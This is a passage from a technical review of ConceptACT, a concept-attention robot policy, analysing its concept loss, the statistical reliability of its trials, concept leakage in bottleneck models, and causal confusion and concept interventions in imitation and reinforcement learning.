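One possible explanation is the strength of the concept loss. If both versions used the weight of 0.2 and the published equations are exact, the heads received much stronger supervision, because the second softmax weakens the corrections in the attention version. At the start of training, when every colour has a probability of 25%, the correction to the score for "red" is −0.675 in the heads and −0.169, summed over all tokens, in the attention layer. The heads' loss may therefore have made the shared encoder less useful for controlling the arm. The results on the ordering task fit this explanation, since that task has the larger concept loss and the heads reduced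 performance most there. A few runs with smaller weights would test it.

The choice of token could matter too. If the heads relied on what the style variable $z$ reveals about the demonstrated movement, they would train the encoder to extract little from the image. ACT's own loss discourages encoding concepts in $z$ just for the heads. It penalizes information in $z$ with a weight of 10, while the concept loss has a weight of 0.2, so the added penalty would be at least 50 times the possible reduction in the weighted concept loss. The heads could still use information that $z$ already carries because it helps to predict the movement.

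Other work shows that a side prediction can help ACT. *HiMaCon* adds a concept output to ACT's decoder and reports better performance on the simulated LIBERO-90 tasks. Its concepts do not come from human labels, so the result does not show that heads trained on human labels would improve performance, but it is evidence against the general claim that auxiliary predictions bring negligible benefits.

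### The language-conditioned baseline

*LAV-ACT* (Tripathi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested its policy on pouring with one arm and with two. Karalus and Schwenker retrained that policy on sorting and ordering in two versions, one with specific task descriptions and one with generic ones. The concept-attention policy beat the version with specific descriptions with a probability of 0.65 in sorting and 0.81 in ordering. It beat the version with generic descriptions with a probability of 0.71 in sorting and 0.83 in ordering.

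They read this as further evidence for integration through attention, since LAV-ACT had comparable information as text. But if the specific descriptions named the destination, LAV-ACT had more information, because it was given the destination at run time. Its worse performance would then suggest that knowing the destination was not the main difficulty, or that the policy never learned to use the text. A few dozen object combinations offer little variety for learning what a sentence means. The comparison also changes both the visual encoder and the source of the information, so it can't isolate the effect of attention.

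### Sorting, grasping and drops on the border

A concept such as "red" should help the robot more in choosing an area than in closing the gripper around a cube. The sorting score combines both skills, so it is hard to tell which one accounts for the improvement.

If Karalus and Schwenker rescaled the scores by dividing them by three, the optimality gaps imply that ACT averaged 1.35 points over the whole of training and concept attention averaged 2.05. If half of the objects that ACT placed were in the right area, each placement was worth 2.5 points on average, so at most 54% of ACT's attempts can have ended in a placement. Moving all of those objects to the right area would raise ACT's average to 1.62 at most. The remaining 0.43 points of concept attention's lead must then come from attempts in which ACT failed to grasp the object or to place it in either area.

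A policy can also gain those points without grasping better. Karalus and Schwenker observed that ACT often dropped objects on the border between the two areas or left them balanced on an edge, and that ConceptACT never did. If such a drop counts as a failed placement, it scores 1, so a policy that doesn't settle on one area can lose two points instead of one.

ACT's loss helps to explain the behaviour. When areas A and B are equally likely, every joint position between the two demonstrated ones has the same expected L1 error, so training doesn't favour either area over the border. If the policy can identify the right area, training favours moving there.

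Karalus and Schwenker take the absence of border drops as a sign that ConceptACT captured the task's structure better. That may be right, but they give no counts, and there is a less interesting possible explanation. The hyperparameter table indicates that the labels included the target area, and a network trained on that label could learn to settle on one area without learning why the object belongs there. The target label can't explain why the attention layer did better than the heads, since both presumably learned from the same labels, but it could explain part of the advantage over ACT, which had no labels. Training once with only the target label and once with only colour and shape would show whether it does.

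A high score on the test objects also does not show that the policy combines colour and shape, as the sorting rule requires. A red cube and a yellow block differ in both, so a policy could tell them apart by either property alone.

### How far ten attempts can be trusted

Testing a robot takes time because someone has to put the objects back after each attempt. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that manipulation studies often stop at 10 to 60 trials and don't report whether their comparisons are statistically valid. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) gives similar numbers and warns that adding trials after seeing the results can make a chance difference look real unless the statistical test accounts for this.

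Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a single policy's success rate. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, puts the 95% interval for a success rate near 50% at about ±30 percentage points with ten attempts and about ±10 with 100. Each evaluation of ConceptACT had ten attempts, but ten seeds bring the total to 100 per method and setting. Those 100 are not fully independent, since attempts with the same trained policy tend to succeed or fail together.

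Repeating the training is a strength of the study. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) criticises a well-known benchmark for using one training seed per baseline, which makes it impossible to tell a better method from a lucky run. The short evaluations add random error to the individual scores, which would tend to pull a probability of improvement towards 0.5. This error is therefore more likely to have reduced ConceptACT's measured advantage than to have produced it.

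The learning-speed result is less certain because it comes from one task and five seeds. Agarwal and colleagues found that, for single Atari games, intervals of this kind needed at least 20 to 30 runs before they were about as reliable as their stated confidence level. With five seeds, the interval of 0.27 to 0.40 is probably too narrow, though the difference from ACT is large enough that it may well hold with a wider interval.

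Besides chance, the way trials are run can introduce error. In an example evaluation in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), the person running the trials didn't know which policy was in control, had no part in the training, and used an image overlay to put the objects in the same positions for both policies. Karalus and Schwenker don't mention blinding. Blinding would matter most for the border drops, where someone has to decide whether an object half across a line counts as placed.

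### A better score and the read-out

The results make it likely that training with the concept-attention layer improved the policy, at least on these two tasks and within this training budget. They don't establish that the arm acts on the concepts shown on the screen.

The concept loss may have made colour and shape easier to find in the original tokens, which reach the decoder through the bypass path. A policy that used only those tokens would then sort better than ACT because of its concept labels, but overwriting "red" with "yellow" would not change where it puts the cube. A policy whose decoder relied entirely on the blends could have the same score.

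We can learn equally little about the read-out from a poor score. The heads may have predicted colour and shape perfectly while the arm missed the cube, and without figures for concept accuracy we can't rule out that the worst policy in the study had the most accurate read-out. Karalus and Schwenker leave to future work how concept-guided learning could make the policy's internal representations more interpretable.

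## Whether a concept prediction carries only its concept

An accurate concept prediction can still carry information beyond its label. Suppose ConceptACT's colour weights take the following values in two scenes, each with a red cube on the table.

| Position of the cube | Red | Blue | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square to the gripper | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Turned by thirty degrees | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

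The screen shows "red, 0.90" both times, but the concept-attention layer multiplies all four weights by its learned colour vectors, so it passes on two different blends. The projection after it can magnify the difference, and the decoder could learn to turn the gripper whenever the green weight is larger than the blue. The colour prediction would then carry extra information, called leakage, about the cube's angle, which the screen doesn't show.

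The concept loss does little to discourage it. With a hard label, ordinary cross-entropy depends only on the 0.90 given to the labelled class, not on how the network divides the rest. With label smoothing, the loss is lowest when the rest is divided evenly, but at $\epsilon=0.1$ the loss for each row of the table is only 0.024 higher than for an even division. If ConceptACT's loss applies a second softmax, as in its published equations, the difference is about 0.0002.

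An uneven split can also reflect uncertainty about the colour, as when a lamp gives one side of the table a bluish tint and the prediction puts more weight on blue there. The split is leakage when it depends on something other than how the colour looks.

Leakage of the cube's angle into the concept prediction changes what the 0.90 means, but the angle's presence in the original tokens on the bypass path does not. A bypass path could prevent leakage by giving the network an easier way to pass on the angle. Experiments with classifiers, which supply most of the evidence on leakage, show that this depends on how the concept values reach the rest of the network.

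### What concept predictors respond to

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues examined concept predictors with saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence a prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga, in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), summarises their result as showing that a predictor can be accurate without relying only on features specific to its concept. He also cites *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2025), which he co-wrote, as showing that concept representations may depend on parts of the image outside the concept's location. A prediction of wing colour, for instance, might depend on the beak.

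The usual labels for the bird photographs make this more likely. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez explain in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* that if most ravens in the collection have black wings, every raven is labelled "black wings". A network that recognises ravens by their beaks can then predict the label correctly even when the wings are hidden.

ConceptACT's sorting recordings allow a similar shortcut. The yellow blocks were held out for testing, so every yellow object in training was a cube. The network could use shape to help predict "yellow", and the colour weights would then carry information about shape.

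### Extra information in soft concepts

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage even when they trained the concept predictor first and without the task, so that the task loss could not reshape the concepts as it can in joint training. They used handwritten digits, with "is a 4" and "is a 5" as the concepts and odd or even as the task, and removed all fours and fives from the data. The true concept labels were then "no" for every image, so a classifier that used them could only guess, with 50% accuracy. A classifier that used the predicted probabilities reached 69%.

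The probabilities help because they also reflect how much an image looks like a 4. Some digits look more like a 4 than others, so a small probability is still evidence of which digit it is. The output for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and position along that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy.

A second experiment used three mutually exclusive concepts, as in a colour class. Mahinpei and colleagues generated points with two features each, and drew a task boundary that cut across the concepts. The concept predictor was right for 87.0% of the points. The accuracy of the task network depended on what it received:

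| Input to the task network | Task accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concepts | 74.5% |
| Predicted concepts, limited to values between 0 and 1 | 89.5% |
| Predicted concepts, unlimited values | 95.9% |
| The original two features | 99.3% |

The imperfect predictions were more useful than the true concepts because they preserved much of the layout of the original points, and unbounded values preserved more of it. The logits in ConceptACT-Heads are also unbounded, but any extra information in them cannot reach the arm.

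Leakage grows when the concept list lacks something the task needs. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' tests, the task was to decide whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but only the signs of the first two were labelled as concepts. When those two signs differ, the answer depends on the third number and is equally likely to be yes or no, so a model using only the true concepts can reach at most 75% accuracy. The corresponding limit on the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, is 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck with two soft concepts reached an AUC of 0.999. Each of its two units also predicted the sign of the unlabelled number with an AUC of about 0.75, although the true concepts carried no information about it.

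Mahinpei and colleagues then added a third, unlabelled unit that could have taken over encoding the missing sign, but it did not do so consistently. Its AUC for that sign was 0.4, with a spread of 0.4 across training runs, and in some runs it encoded information about the labelled concepts instead. Extra capacity alone therefore does not ensure that each labelled unit encodes only its own concept.

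### Hard concepts and side channels

Havasi and colleagues illustrate leakage with two concepts that cats and dogs share, "fur" and "tail". A joint model can give "fur" a slightly higher probability for cats and "tail" a slightly higher probability for dogs. The label predictor can then tell the animals apart by comparing the two probabilities, while a person sees "fur" and "tail" for both.

Hard concepts prevent this leakage. Havasi and colleagues randomly draw yes-or-no values according to the predicted probabilities, pass them to a label predictor trained on true concepts, and average the results over 200 draws. The average still depends on the probabilities, but the label predictor could not have learned to use extra information encoded in them. The models compared as follows on the bird photographs.

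| Model | All concepts right at once | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, $\lambda=1$ | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda=0.1$ | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda=0.01$ | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With the lowest concept-loss weight, the model identified the species about as well as the best models but got all 112 concepts right only 0.1% of the time. Its individual concept predictions may be better than that figure makes them look, since an average accuracy of 94% per concept would produce it if errors were independent.

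The autoregressive model predicts concepts one at a time, using earlier predictions to make later ones. It can learn, for example, that an animal with fur is unlikely to have scales. Relying on such links would be risky for ConceptACT, because its tests use new combinations of colour and shape. An autoregressive version could learn from the recordings that yellow objects are cubes, then predict the wrong shape for yellow blocks that are not cubes.

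Making ConceptACT's weights hard would not be enough to prevent leakage either. A hard choice among four colours carries at most two bits, but the decoder receives a separate blend for each of 602 tokens, so the choices together could carry up to 1,204 bits, enough to describe the cube's position in detail. The limit would be two bits only if the policy first averaged the weights, chose one colour, and gave every token the same colour vector.

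For tasks with incomplete concepts, Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no values, 100 of them for the bird task. The model with the side channel matched the soft model's accuracy. When a small extra network predicted the unnamed values from the named concepts alone, so that the side channel added no information, accuracy fell to that of the hard model without a side channel. Havasi and colleagues conclude that the side channel had carried the information that the soft model leaked.

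Unlike in Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment, the extra units here captured the missing information, probably because the label predictor was trained on true, hard concepts, so the named units could not carry anything else. ConceptACT combines a bypass path with soft weights, so it is more like Mahinpei and colleagues' model, whose extra unit did not capture the missing information.

Havasi and colleagues also define a completeness score,

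$$C=\frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,x)},$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The score is 1 if the concepts $c$ contain everything that the input $x$ reveals about the output $y$. In the sorting task, colour and shape have a completeness of 1 for the choice of area, because the rule uses nothing else. For the joint targets the score would be much lower, since they also depend on where the cube lies.

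### Two measures of leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare the information in a predicted concept with the information in the true one. Their *concepts-task leakage* for concept $i$ is

$$CTL_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity before anything is known. Some connection with the task is legitimate, since red cubes do go to Area A, so the score counts only the excess. *Interconcept leakage* does the same for pairs of concepts. If $r(a,b)$ is the information that $a$ and $b$ share, divided by the geometric mean of their entropies, the score is

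$$ICL_{ij}=\max\big(0,\ r(\hat c_i,\hat c_j)-r(c_i,c_j)\big).$$

Averaging over concepts or pairs gives one score of each kind for a whole model.

They illustrate the problem with two yes-or-no concepts and a task whose answer is "yes" if either concept is true. The hard model's values for the first concept clustered near 0 and 1, apart from some uncertain cases around 0.5. With soft concepts and $\lambda=1$, the values also varied with the second concept and the answer. At $\lambda=0.01$, they were distributed more like the answer than like the first concept. The invented numbers below show how this can happen even when every concept is predicted correctly.

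| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Answer | Faithful prediction of concept 1 | Leaky prediction of concept 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With a threshold of 0.5, both predictions are always right. If the four rows are equally likely, the true concept 1 removes 38% of the uncertainty about the answer, while the leaky prediction removes all of it, so its concepts-task leakage is 0.62. The value 0.4 also occurs only when concept 2 is true. If the predictions of concept 2 are faithful, the interconcept leakage is 0.41, although the two true concepts are independent.

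Parisini and colleagues found models in which the same thing happened. On computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, two soft models had concept and task accuracies of 1.000. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model's task accuracy held up, while the other's fell 67 percentage points short of what true concepts allow. Leakage could therefore still be severe even if the concepts shown on a robot's screen were highly accurate.

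Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information about the output that the predicted concepts add once all the true ones are known:

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c).$$

To estimate it, they train one classifier to predict $y$ from the true concepts and another to predict $y$ from both the true and predicted concepts. The estimate is the difference between the two classifiers' average log losses. They tested the measure on artificial data in which they controlled how much extra information entered the concept values. The estimates generally followed the true trend, most reliably when the classifiers were gradient-boosted decision trees. Some other classifiers produced negative estimates, which must be errors because the quantity cannot be negative.

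The two measures can disagree completely. In the either-or example, the two true concepts already determine the answer, so the leaky prediction adds nothing and Makonnen and colleagues' measure is zero. That measure detects information that the concept list lacks, while Parisini and colleagues' scores also detect information that is in the wrong concept's prediction. Such misplaced information matters to someone reading a screen, because a value labelled "concept 1" should not depend on concept 2. However, the concepts-task score is calculated by subtraction, so it is zero if a poor prediction loses some information about its own concept and gains an equal amount from elsewhere.

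### The weight on the concept loss

Both groups found that leakage falls as the weight $\lambda$ rises. Makonnen and colleagues saw this in a preliminary experiment with jointly trained soft models and 10,000 artificial examples. In Parisini and colleagues' larger set of experiments, leakage never reached zero, and its minimum was higher for models that passed on logits than for those that passed on probabilities. Beyond a weight of about 10, training often went wrong. On one dataset, only three of five runs reached 90% task accuracy, and on another, leakage rose again.

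A high weight on the concept loss does not remove the other causes of leakage. Parisini and colleagues deleted about a third of the concepts from three datasets and trained models at three weights. Leakage was higher than with the full list in eight of the nine comparisons. It was also higher in seven of nine comparisons when the final classifier was too simple to represent the relation between concepts and task. In that case, the network does part of the classification earlier and encodes the result in the concept values.

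By contrast, Parisini and colleagues found that in concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector computed from the image, stronger supervision made each vector carry more information about the other concepts. ConceptACT's colour vectors are less flexible. They stay fixed after training and only the weights vary with the scene, so each token's colour blend can vary in only three independent ways.

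For ConceptACT, the form of the concept loss may matter more than its weight of 0.2. With ordinary label smoothing, the target for a red object is 0.925 on red, which leaves 0.075 that the network can divide among the other colours in informative ways. If the published equations are exact, the second softmax instead keeps pushing every token's weight on red towards 1. If the weights reached 1, the blends for all red objects would be identical and could carry no information except "red". This flaw makes the scores poor measures of confidence, but it could also reduce leakage, unless the action loss counteracts this effect.

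### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that removing all leakage is the wrong goal when the concept list is incomplete. He trained bird classifiers with 22 of the usual 112 concepts. A model with independently trained parts and no information beyond the concepts identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 additional unlabelled units identified 73.3%, and its concept predictions were about as good (mean AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.939). To get this result, he added a training term that rewards correct answers when the true concepts replace the predicted ones.

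He proposes two conditions for what he calls benign leakage. Let $R$ be the residual, meaning everything the network passes on besides the named concepts, and let $\bar C_i$ be the part of the representation that changes when someone corrects concept $i$. The conditions are

$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)$$

and

$$I(Y;\bar C_i\mid R_i,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i}).$$

The first requires the residual to supply the information the concepts lack. The second requires $\bar C_i$ to contribute as much as the true concept does when all the others are known, so information about colour must come from the part named "colour".

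ConceptACT satisfies the first condition because the original tokens contain all the encoder's information. If we count those tokens as the residual, it fails the second. The colour blend adds no information once the tokens are known, so the left side is zero. The right side is above zero because the choice of area depends on colour as well as shape. To meet the definition, ConceptACT would need a residual with less colour information.

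The argument from accuracy is even stronger for robots than for bird classifiers, because a bird classifier with too few concepts can still identify some species, while a robot whose only concepts are "red" and "cube" cannot locate the cube.

Espinosa Zarlenga's claim that models with extra units can be as interpretable as strict ones is less convincing. He compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models' final classifiers and found that 4.31 of the five matched on average, compared with 4.45 for two strict models that differed only in their random seed. But hundreds of smaller weights can together outweigh five large ones. The accuracy gap also means that, for at least a quarter of all the photographs, the model with extra units was right and the strict model was wrong. For those birds, the named concepts probably leave out something that decided the answer.

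He replies that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This confuses explaining why the model gave an answer with explaining how to get the right one. If a strict model with hard concepts mistakes a crow for a raven, its concept values and final classifier completely account for that answer, even though we can't learn from them how to recognise a crow.

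His strongest example also keeps the additional information in separate units, which this report calls a bypass path. It supports giving a robot's decoder the cube's position through another channel, but not letting a colour weight also encode the position, because a person would then misread that weight.

### Keeping colour out of the residual

If a policy needs a residual, engineers can try to keep the named concepts out of it. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) studies three ways to do this in classifiers. In each, the final classifier trains on true concepts, and only the residual learns from the task loss.

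- *Iterative normalisation* transforms the concept and residual values together in each batch so that they are approximately uncorrelated.
- A *cross-correlation penalty* adds the squared correlations between concept and residual values to the loss. As printed, the formula skips pairs with the same index, so the first residual value could copy the first concept at no cost.
- *Mutual-information minimisation* trains another network to predict the residual from the concepts, uses it to estimate an upper bound on their shared information, and lowers that bound.

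The first two methods remove only linear relationships. If a concept takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and the residual is its square, their correlation is zero, but the residual still reveals whether the concept is 0. Minimising mutual information can in principle remove nonlinear relationships too, but only as well as the additional network can estimate the mutual information.

Zabounidis and colleagues propose testing the separation by swapping residuals between examples. If the concepts are complete and the classifier relies on them, a random residual should barely affect accuracy. If the concepts are incomplete, accuracy should fall, because the classifier needs the residual for information the concepts don't provide. Their example uses photographs in 100 categories, with 20 broader groups as concepts. Each group contains five categories, so the classifier needs the residual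 to tell them apart.

They also mention earlier work in which Oguntola and colleagues used mutual information to reduce leakage in reinforcement-learning agents and reported higher rewards, so the approach is not limited to classifiers. In a robot arm, however, removing all information about shape from the residual could make grasping worse, because the gripper needs the object's outline, which also reveals whether it is a cube or a cylinder. Colour is a better candidate for removal, since the arm needs it to choose an area but not to close the gripper.

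### What engineers could measure on a robot

Many of these tests need only recorded images and true labels, so engineers could run them on ConceptACT without new robot trials.

One could test whether the colour weights reveal pickup location by training a small classifier to predict the location from the four average weights. The images would show red objects before the robot lifts them. There are five locations, so with equal numbers of images from each, accuracy clearly above 20% would mean that the weights carry information about location or something that varies with it, such as lighting. Each recording should go entirely into the training set or the test set, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and the classifier could memorise them.

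To find out how much of this leakage comes from learning to control the arm, engineers could repeat the test on a network trained with the concept loss alone. Mahinpei and colleagues' results suggest that this network would leak too, but any additional leakage in the full policy would probably come from the action loss. Running the test at several values of $\lambda$ would show whether stronger concept supervision reduces the leakage.

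The same test on all 602 tokens should be interpreted differently. If the weights for "red" are high only where the cube is, they reveal its position. This is leakage under a strict definition, but a person looking at the attention map would want to see the position. That justification doesn't apply to the average on the screen, which is meant to report only colour.

Parisini and colleagues' scores need a baseline computed from the true labels. If the eight kinds of object in the sorting recordings appeared equally often, true colour and shape would share information, with a normalised value of 0.27, and only the excess would count as interconcept leakage. Under the rule in the appendix's equation, the true colour would also remove about 27% of the uncertainty about the area, so that is the baseline for a concepts-task score.

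Makonnen and colleagues' measure would be uninformative for the choice of area, because colour and shape determine it completely. It would work better for the joint targets. Engineers could predict each target from the true labels and the current joint positions, then add the predicted colour weights as inputs and measure how much the error shrinks. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, with variance $\sigma_1^2$ before and $\sigma_2^2$ after, the leakage for that joint is about $\tfrac12\log_2(\sigma_1^2/\sigma_2^2)$ bits. A 20% reduction in variance would correspond to 0.16 bits.

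Engineers could test locality by editing the images. They could cut the red cube out of one recording and paste it into the background of another, at the same spot and under the same lighting, so that both the cube and the background remain familiar to the network. If the weight on "red" changes with the background, it depends on more than the cube. They could then paste in a yellow block, which the network never saw in training, and check whether its shape lowers the weight on "yellow".

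## Whether actions depend on the predicted concepts

Even if ConceptACT's colour weights passed all of these tests, so that they were accurate and carried no information except colour, the arm's actions might not depend on them. Testing this requires changing the weights and observing the arm. Seeing the robot succeed is not enough, because a policy trained on demonstrations can copy the right actions while relying on the wrong cues.

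### Copying an action for the wrong reason

The best-known example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), in which two identical networks learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. Both receive pictures of the windscreen and dashboard, but the dashboard is masked for one of them. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Both networks fit the recordings, but only the one without the dashboard drives well. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, and since the light comes on only after braking, that network may never start to brake.

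Testing on held-out recordings does not reveal the mistake, because the light and braking occur together there too. De Haan and colleagues showed this in the video game Pong by printing the player's previous action on the screen as a number. The policy trained with the number predicted held-out demonstrations better than the policy trained without it, but scored lower when it played. They also cite a simulated driving study in which a policy that received the car's past positions predicted the recordings better than one that did not (perplexity 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). When driving in the simulator, the policy with past positions covered about half the distance of the other and had nearly twice as many collisions.

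*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on policies that repeat the previous action, and notes that de Haan and colleagues had added the misleading signal to simplified environments by hand. The problem also arises outside such cases. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, describe the same combination of low error on recordings and poor performance in use as typical of causally confused policies.

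Suppose engineers attach a concept head to the first car's network and train it to predict "pedestrian ahead". The prediction could be right every time, because the pedestrian is visible through the windscreen, even though the car brakes only for the light. A passenger who saw "pedestrian ahead" just before the car stopped would wrongly think it had stopped for the pedestrian.

A concept prediction can also result from the robot's decision instead of contributing to it, just as a brake light comes on because the driver has braked. ConceptACT's policy receives the arm's joint positions, so once the arm has turned towards Area A, the network can predict "Area A" from the arm's pose. Any test of whether the policy uses the concepts should therefore start before the arm turns.

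De Haan and colleagues' solution relies on interventions, which set a variable by hand and so break its connection to whatever normally determines it. If someone switches the brake light on by hand and the human driver does not brake, the light is not what makes the driver brake. Their method trains one network with a mask that determines which of $n$ input factors it can use, so the network represents $2^n$ policies, or 1,024 for ten factors. It then selects a policy by asking the expert what to do in situations where the policies choose different actions, or by running the policies and comparing their rewards.

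These interventions identify the causes of the expert's actions. Interventions on a predicted concept apply the same logic to the policy.

### Correcting concepts in a game of tag

Much of the evidence on such interventions comes from reinforcement learning. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes a strict bottleneck for several agents that act together, each making its own concept estimates. If two agents collide, an engineer can check which one had the wrong estimate of the other's position. To confirm that this error caused the collision, the engineer would have to insert the correct position and see whether the agent then steers away.

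In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) made corrections of this kind on small wheeled robots. Two robots defended a goal against two attackers, and a robot could tag an opponent to remove it from the game. The defenders' policy predicted five concepts: whether an opponent was in range, the attackers' strategy, which opponent to target, and the other team's relative orientation and position. One version of the policy chose actions from these concepts alone, while another also had a path that bypassed them.

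The policies learned in simulation and then controlled real robots, which moved differently. For the version without a bypass, a program replaced wrong predictions with the correct values at every step. The share of games the defenders won depended on which concepts the program corrected:

| Corrected concepts | Simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| All five | 0.84 | 0.95 |
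| Range, strategy and target | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| All except strategy | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Orientation and position | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The increase from 0.25 to 0.95 is strong evidence that the policy acted on its concepts, even though the main real-robot tests had only 20 games each. It also shows that the part of the policy that chose actions still worked on the real robots but was receiving wrong concept values.

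Corrections did not help the version with a bypass, whose win rate on the real robots fell from 0.10 (two wins) to zero. This fits the idea that a bypass weakens interventions, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The version with a bypass had only three of the concepts (range, strategy and target), so nobody could correct orientation or position. Correcting the same three concepts without a bypass didn't help either (third row of the table).

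Correcting more concepts did not always raise the win rate. When orientation and position were correct, correcting range and target as well lowered it from 0.80 to 0.60. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute this partly to larger errors in the predicted strategy. If these tests also had 20 games each, the difference is only four wins and could easily be chance. But a policy trained on its own predictions may have learned to compensate for their typical errors, so an operator who corrects only some predictions could make its behaviour worse.

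Zabounidis and colleagues also fixed individual concepts at chosen values in simulation. When they set the attackers' strategy to "left" or "right", the defenders moved towards that side. Setting "in range" to true made tagging much more likely, and giving both defenders the same target lowered their win rate. These results are more informative than a higher overall win rate because each change in behaviour matches the name of the concept.

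### A shortcut in Pong

A concept can be accurate and control the action but still be the wrong one to use. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found an example in Pong, where a player moves a paddle to return a ball. Their agents take a list of objects and positions, compute relations such as the distance between two objects, and feed these to a decision tree that chooses the action. On nine Atari games, the agents scored about as well as ordinary deep networks or better.

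In one Pong scene, the decision tree chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a slight delay, so the vertical positions of that paddle and the ball had a correlation above 99%. The paddle's position was a good substitute for the ball's as long as the paddle kept following the ball.

Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The scores of both their agents and the ordinary networks fell to the level of random play. Importance maps for the ordinary networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seemed a sensible basis for playing. The maps showed which parts of the image the networks were sensitive to, but not that the networks needed to see the opponent in order to play.

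After Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects, their agents could play both versions of the game. The bottleneck made the shortcut visible and easy to block, but had not prevented the agents from learning it.

These agents got nearly perfect object positions from the game's memory, which a robot with cameras does not have. Adding detection errors noticeably reduced performance in only one of the nine games, although that test used neural networks instead of trees to choose the actions. A later version, *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024), includes components trained without supervision.

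### Concepts that choose a robot arm's next skill

*ConceptTree*, from July 2026, applies a similar design to a real robot arm and trains the policy by imitation. The policy chooses from a fixed list of skills, such as "open the microwave", and separate controllers carry them out.

1. A language model proposes yes-or-no concepts for the task, such as "bread inside microwave", and the researchers remove unsuitable ones.
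2. GPT-5.1, a vision-language model, labels each concept as true or false in the training images. To save work, it labels only the first of the 50 frames kept from each skill, and the program copies its answers to the others.
3. A fixed image network turns each picture into 512 numbers. A small trained layer turns these into concept values between 0 and 1.
4. A decision tree compares one concept value at a time with a threshold until it arrives at a skill. In most experiments, it also receives the concept values from the previous step.

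The researchers tested this on putting away food (Fruits-Snacks), heating bread (Heat-Bread), preparing iced cola (Cola) and brewing coffee (Coffee). The completion rate is the share of the correct skill sequence that the policy completes before its first wrong choice.

| Method | Fruits-Snacks | Heat-Bread | Cola | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptTree | 94.9% | 84.6% | 95.1% | 37.1% |
| ConceptTree without the previous step | 95.6% | 35.7% | 78.4% | 22.6% |
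| Same concepts, linear classifier | 100.0% | 79.7% | 87.3% | 18.2% |
| Vision-language model choosing skills directly | 43.1% | 68.0% | 19.6% | 5.5% |

These rates measure choices rather than finished tasks. When the policy chose wrongly, the researchers recorded the error and had the robot carry out the correct skill. Coffee has eleven steps, so 37.1% means about four correct choices before the first mistake. The figures for the other three tasks may be slightly too high. They are reported for trees with a maximum depth of seven, but an appendix lists the same averages as the best results among depths four to ten.

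The tree's only information about the scene is the concept values, so its choice depends on them by design. Its performance therefore depends on the quality of the concept labels. When scores from CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a phrase, replaced GPT-5.1's labels, performance fell substantially on all four tasks, and the trees became larger, with longer decision paths. A likely reason is that a picture of bread beside a microwave also matches the phrase "bread inside microwave" fairly well.

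Even with good labels, the concept values may encode more than the concepts they are named for. A second loss trains the concept layer to produce values from which a classifier can predict the correct skill. Raising the weight of this loss from 0 to 1 increased the best completion rate on Coffee from 44.0% to 80.4%, but lowered it on Cola from 90.0% to 75.1%. Some of the gain on Coffee could come from leakage, with the concept values encoding the next skill directly.

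*ConceptTree* also reports correcting a concept value by hand. In the bread task, the bread was already in the microwave, so the right skill was to close the door. The value for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just below the tree's threshold of 0.578, and the tree selected opening the door instead. When the researchers raised only this value, to 1.0, the tree selected closing it.

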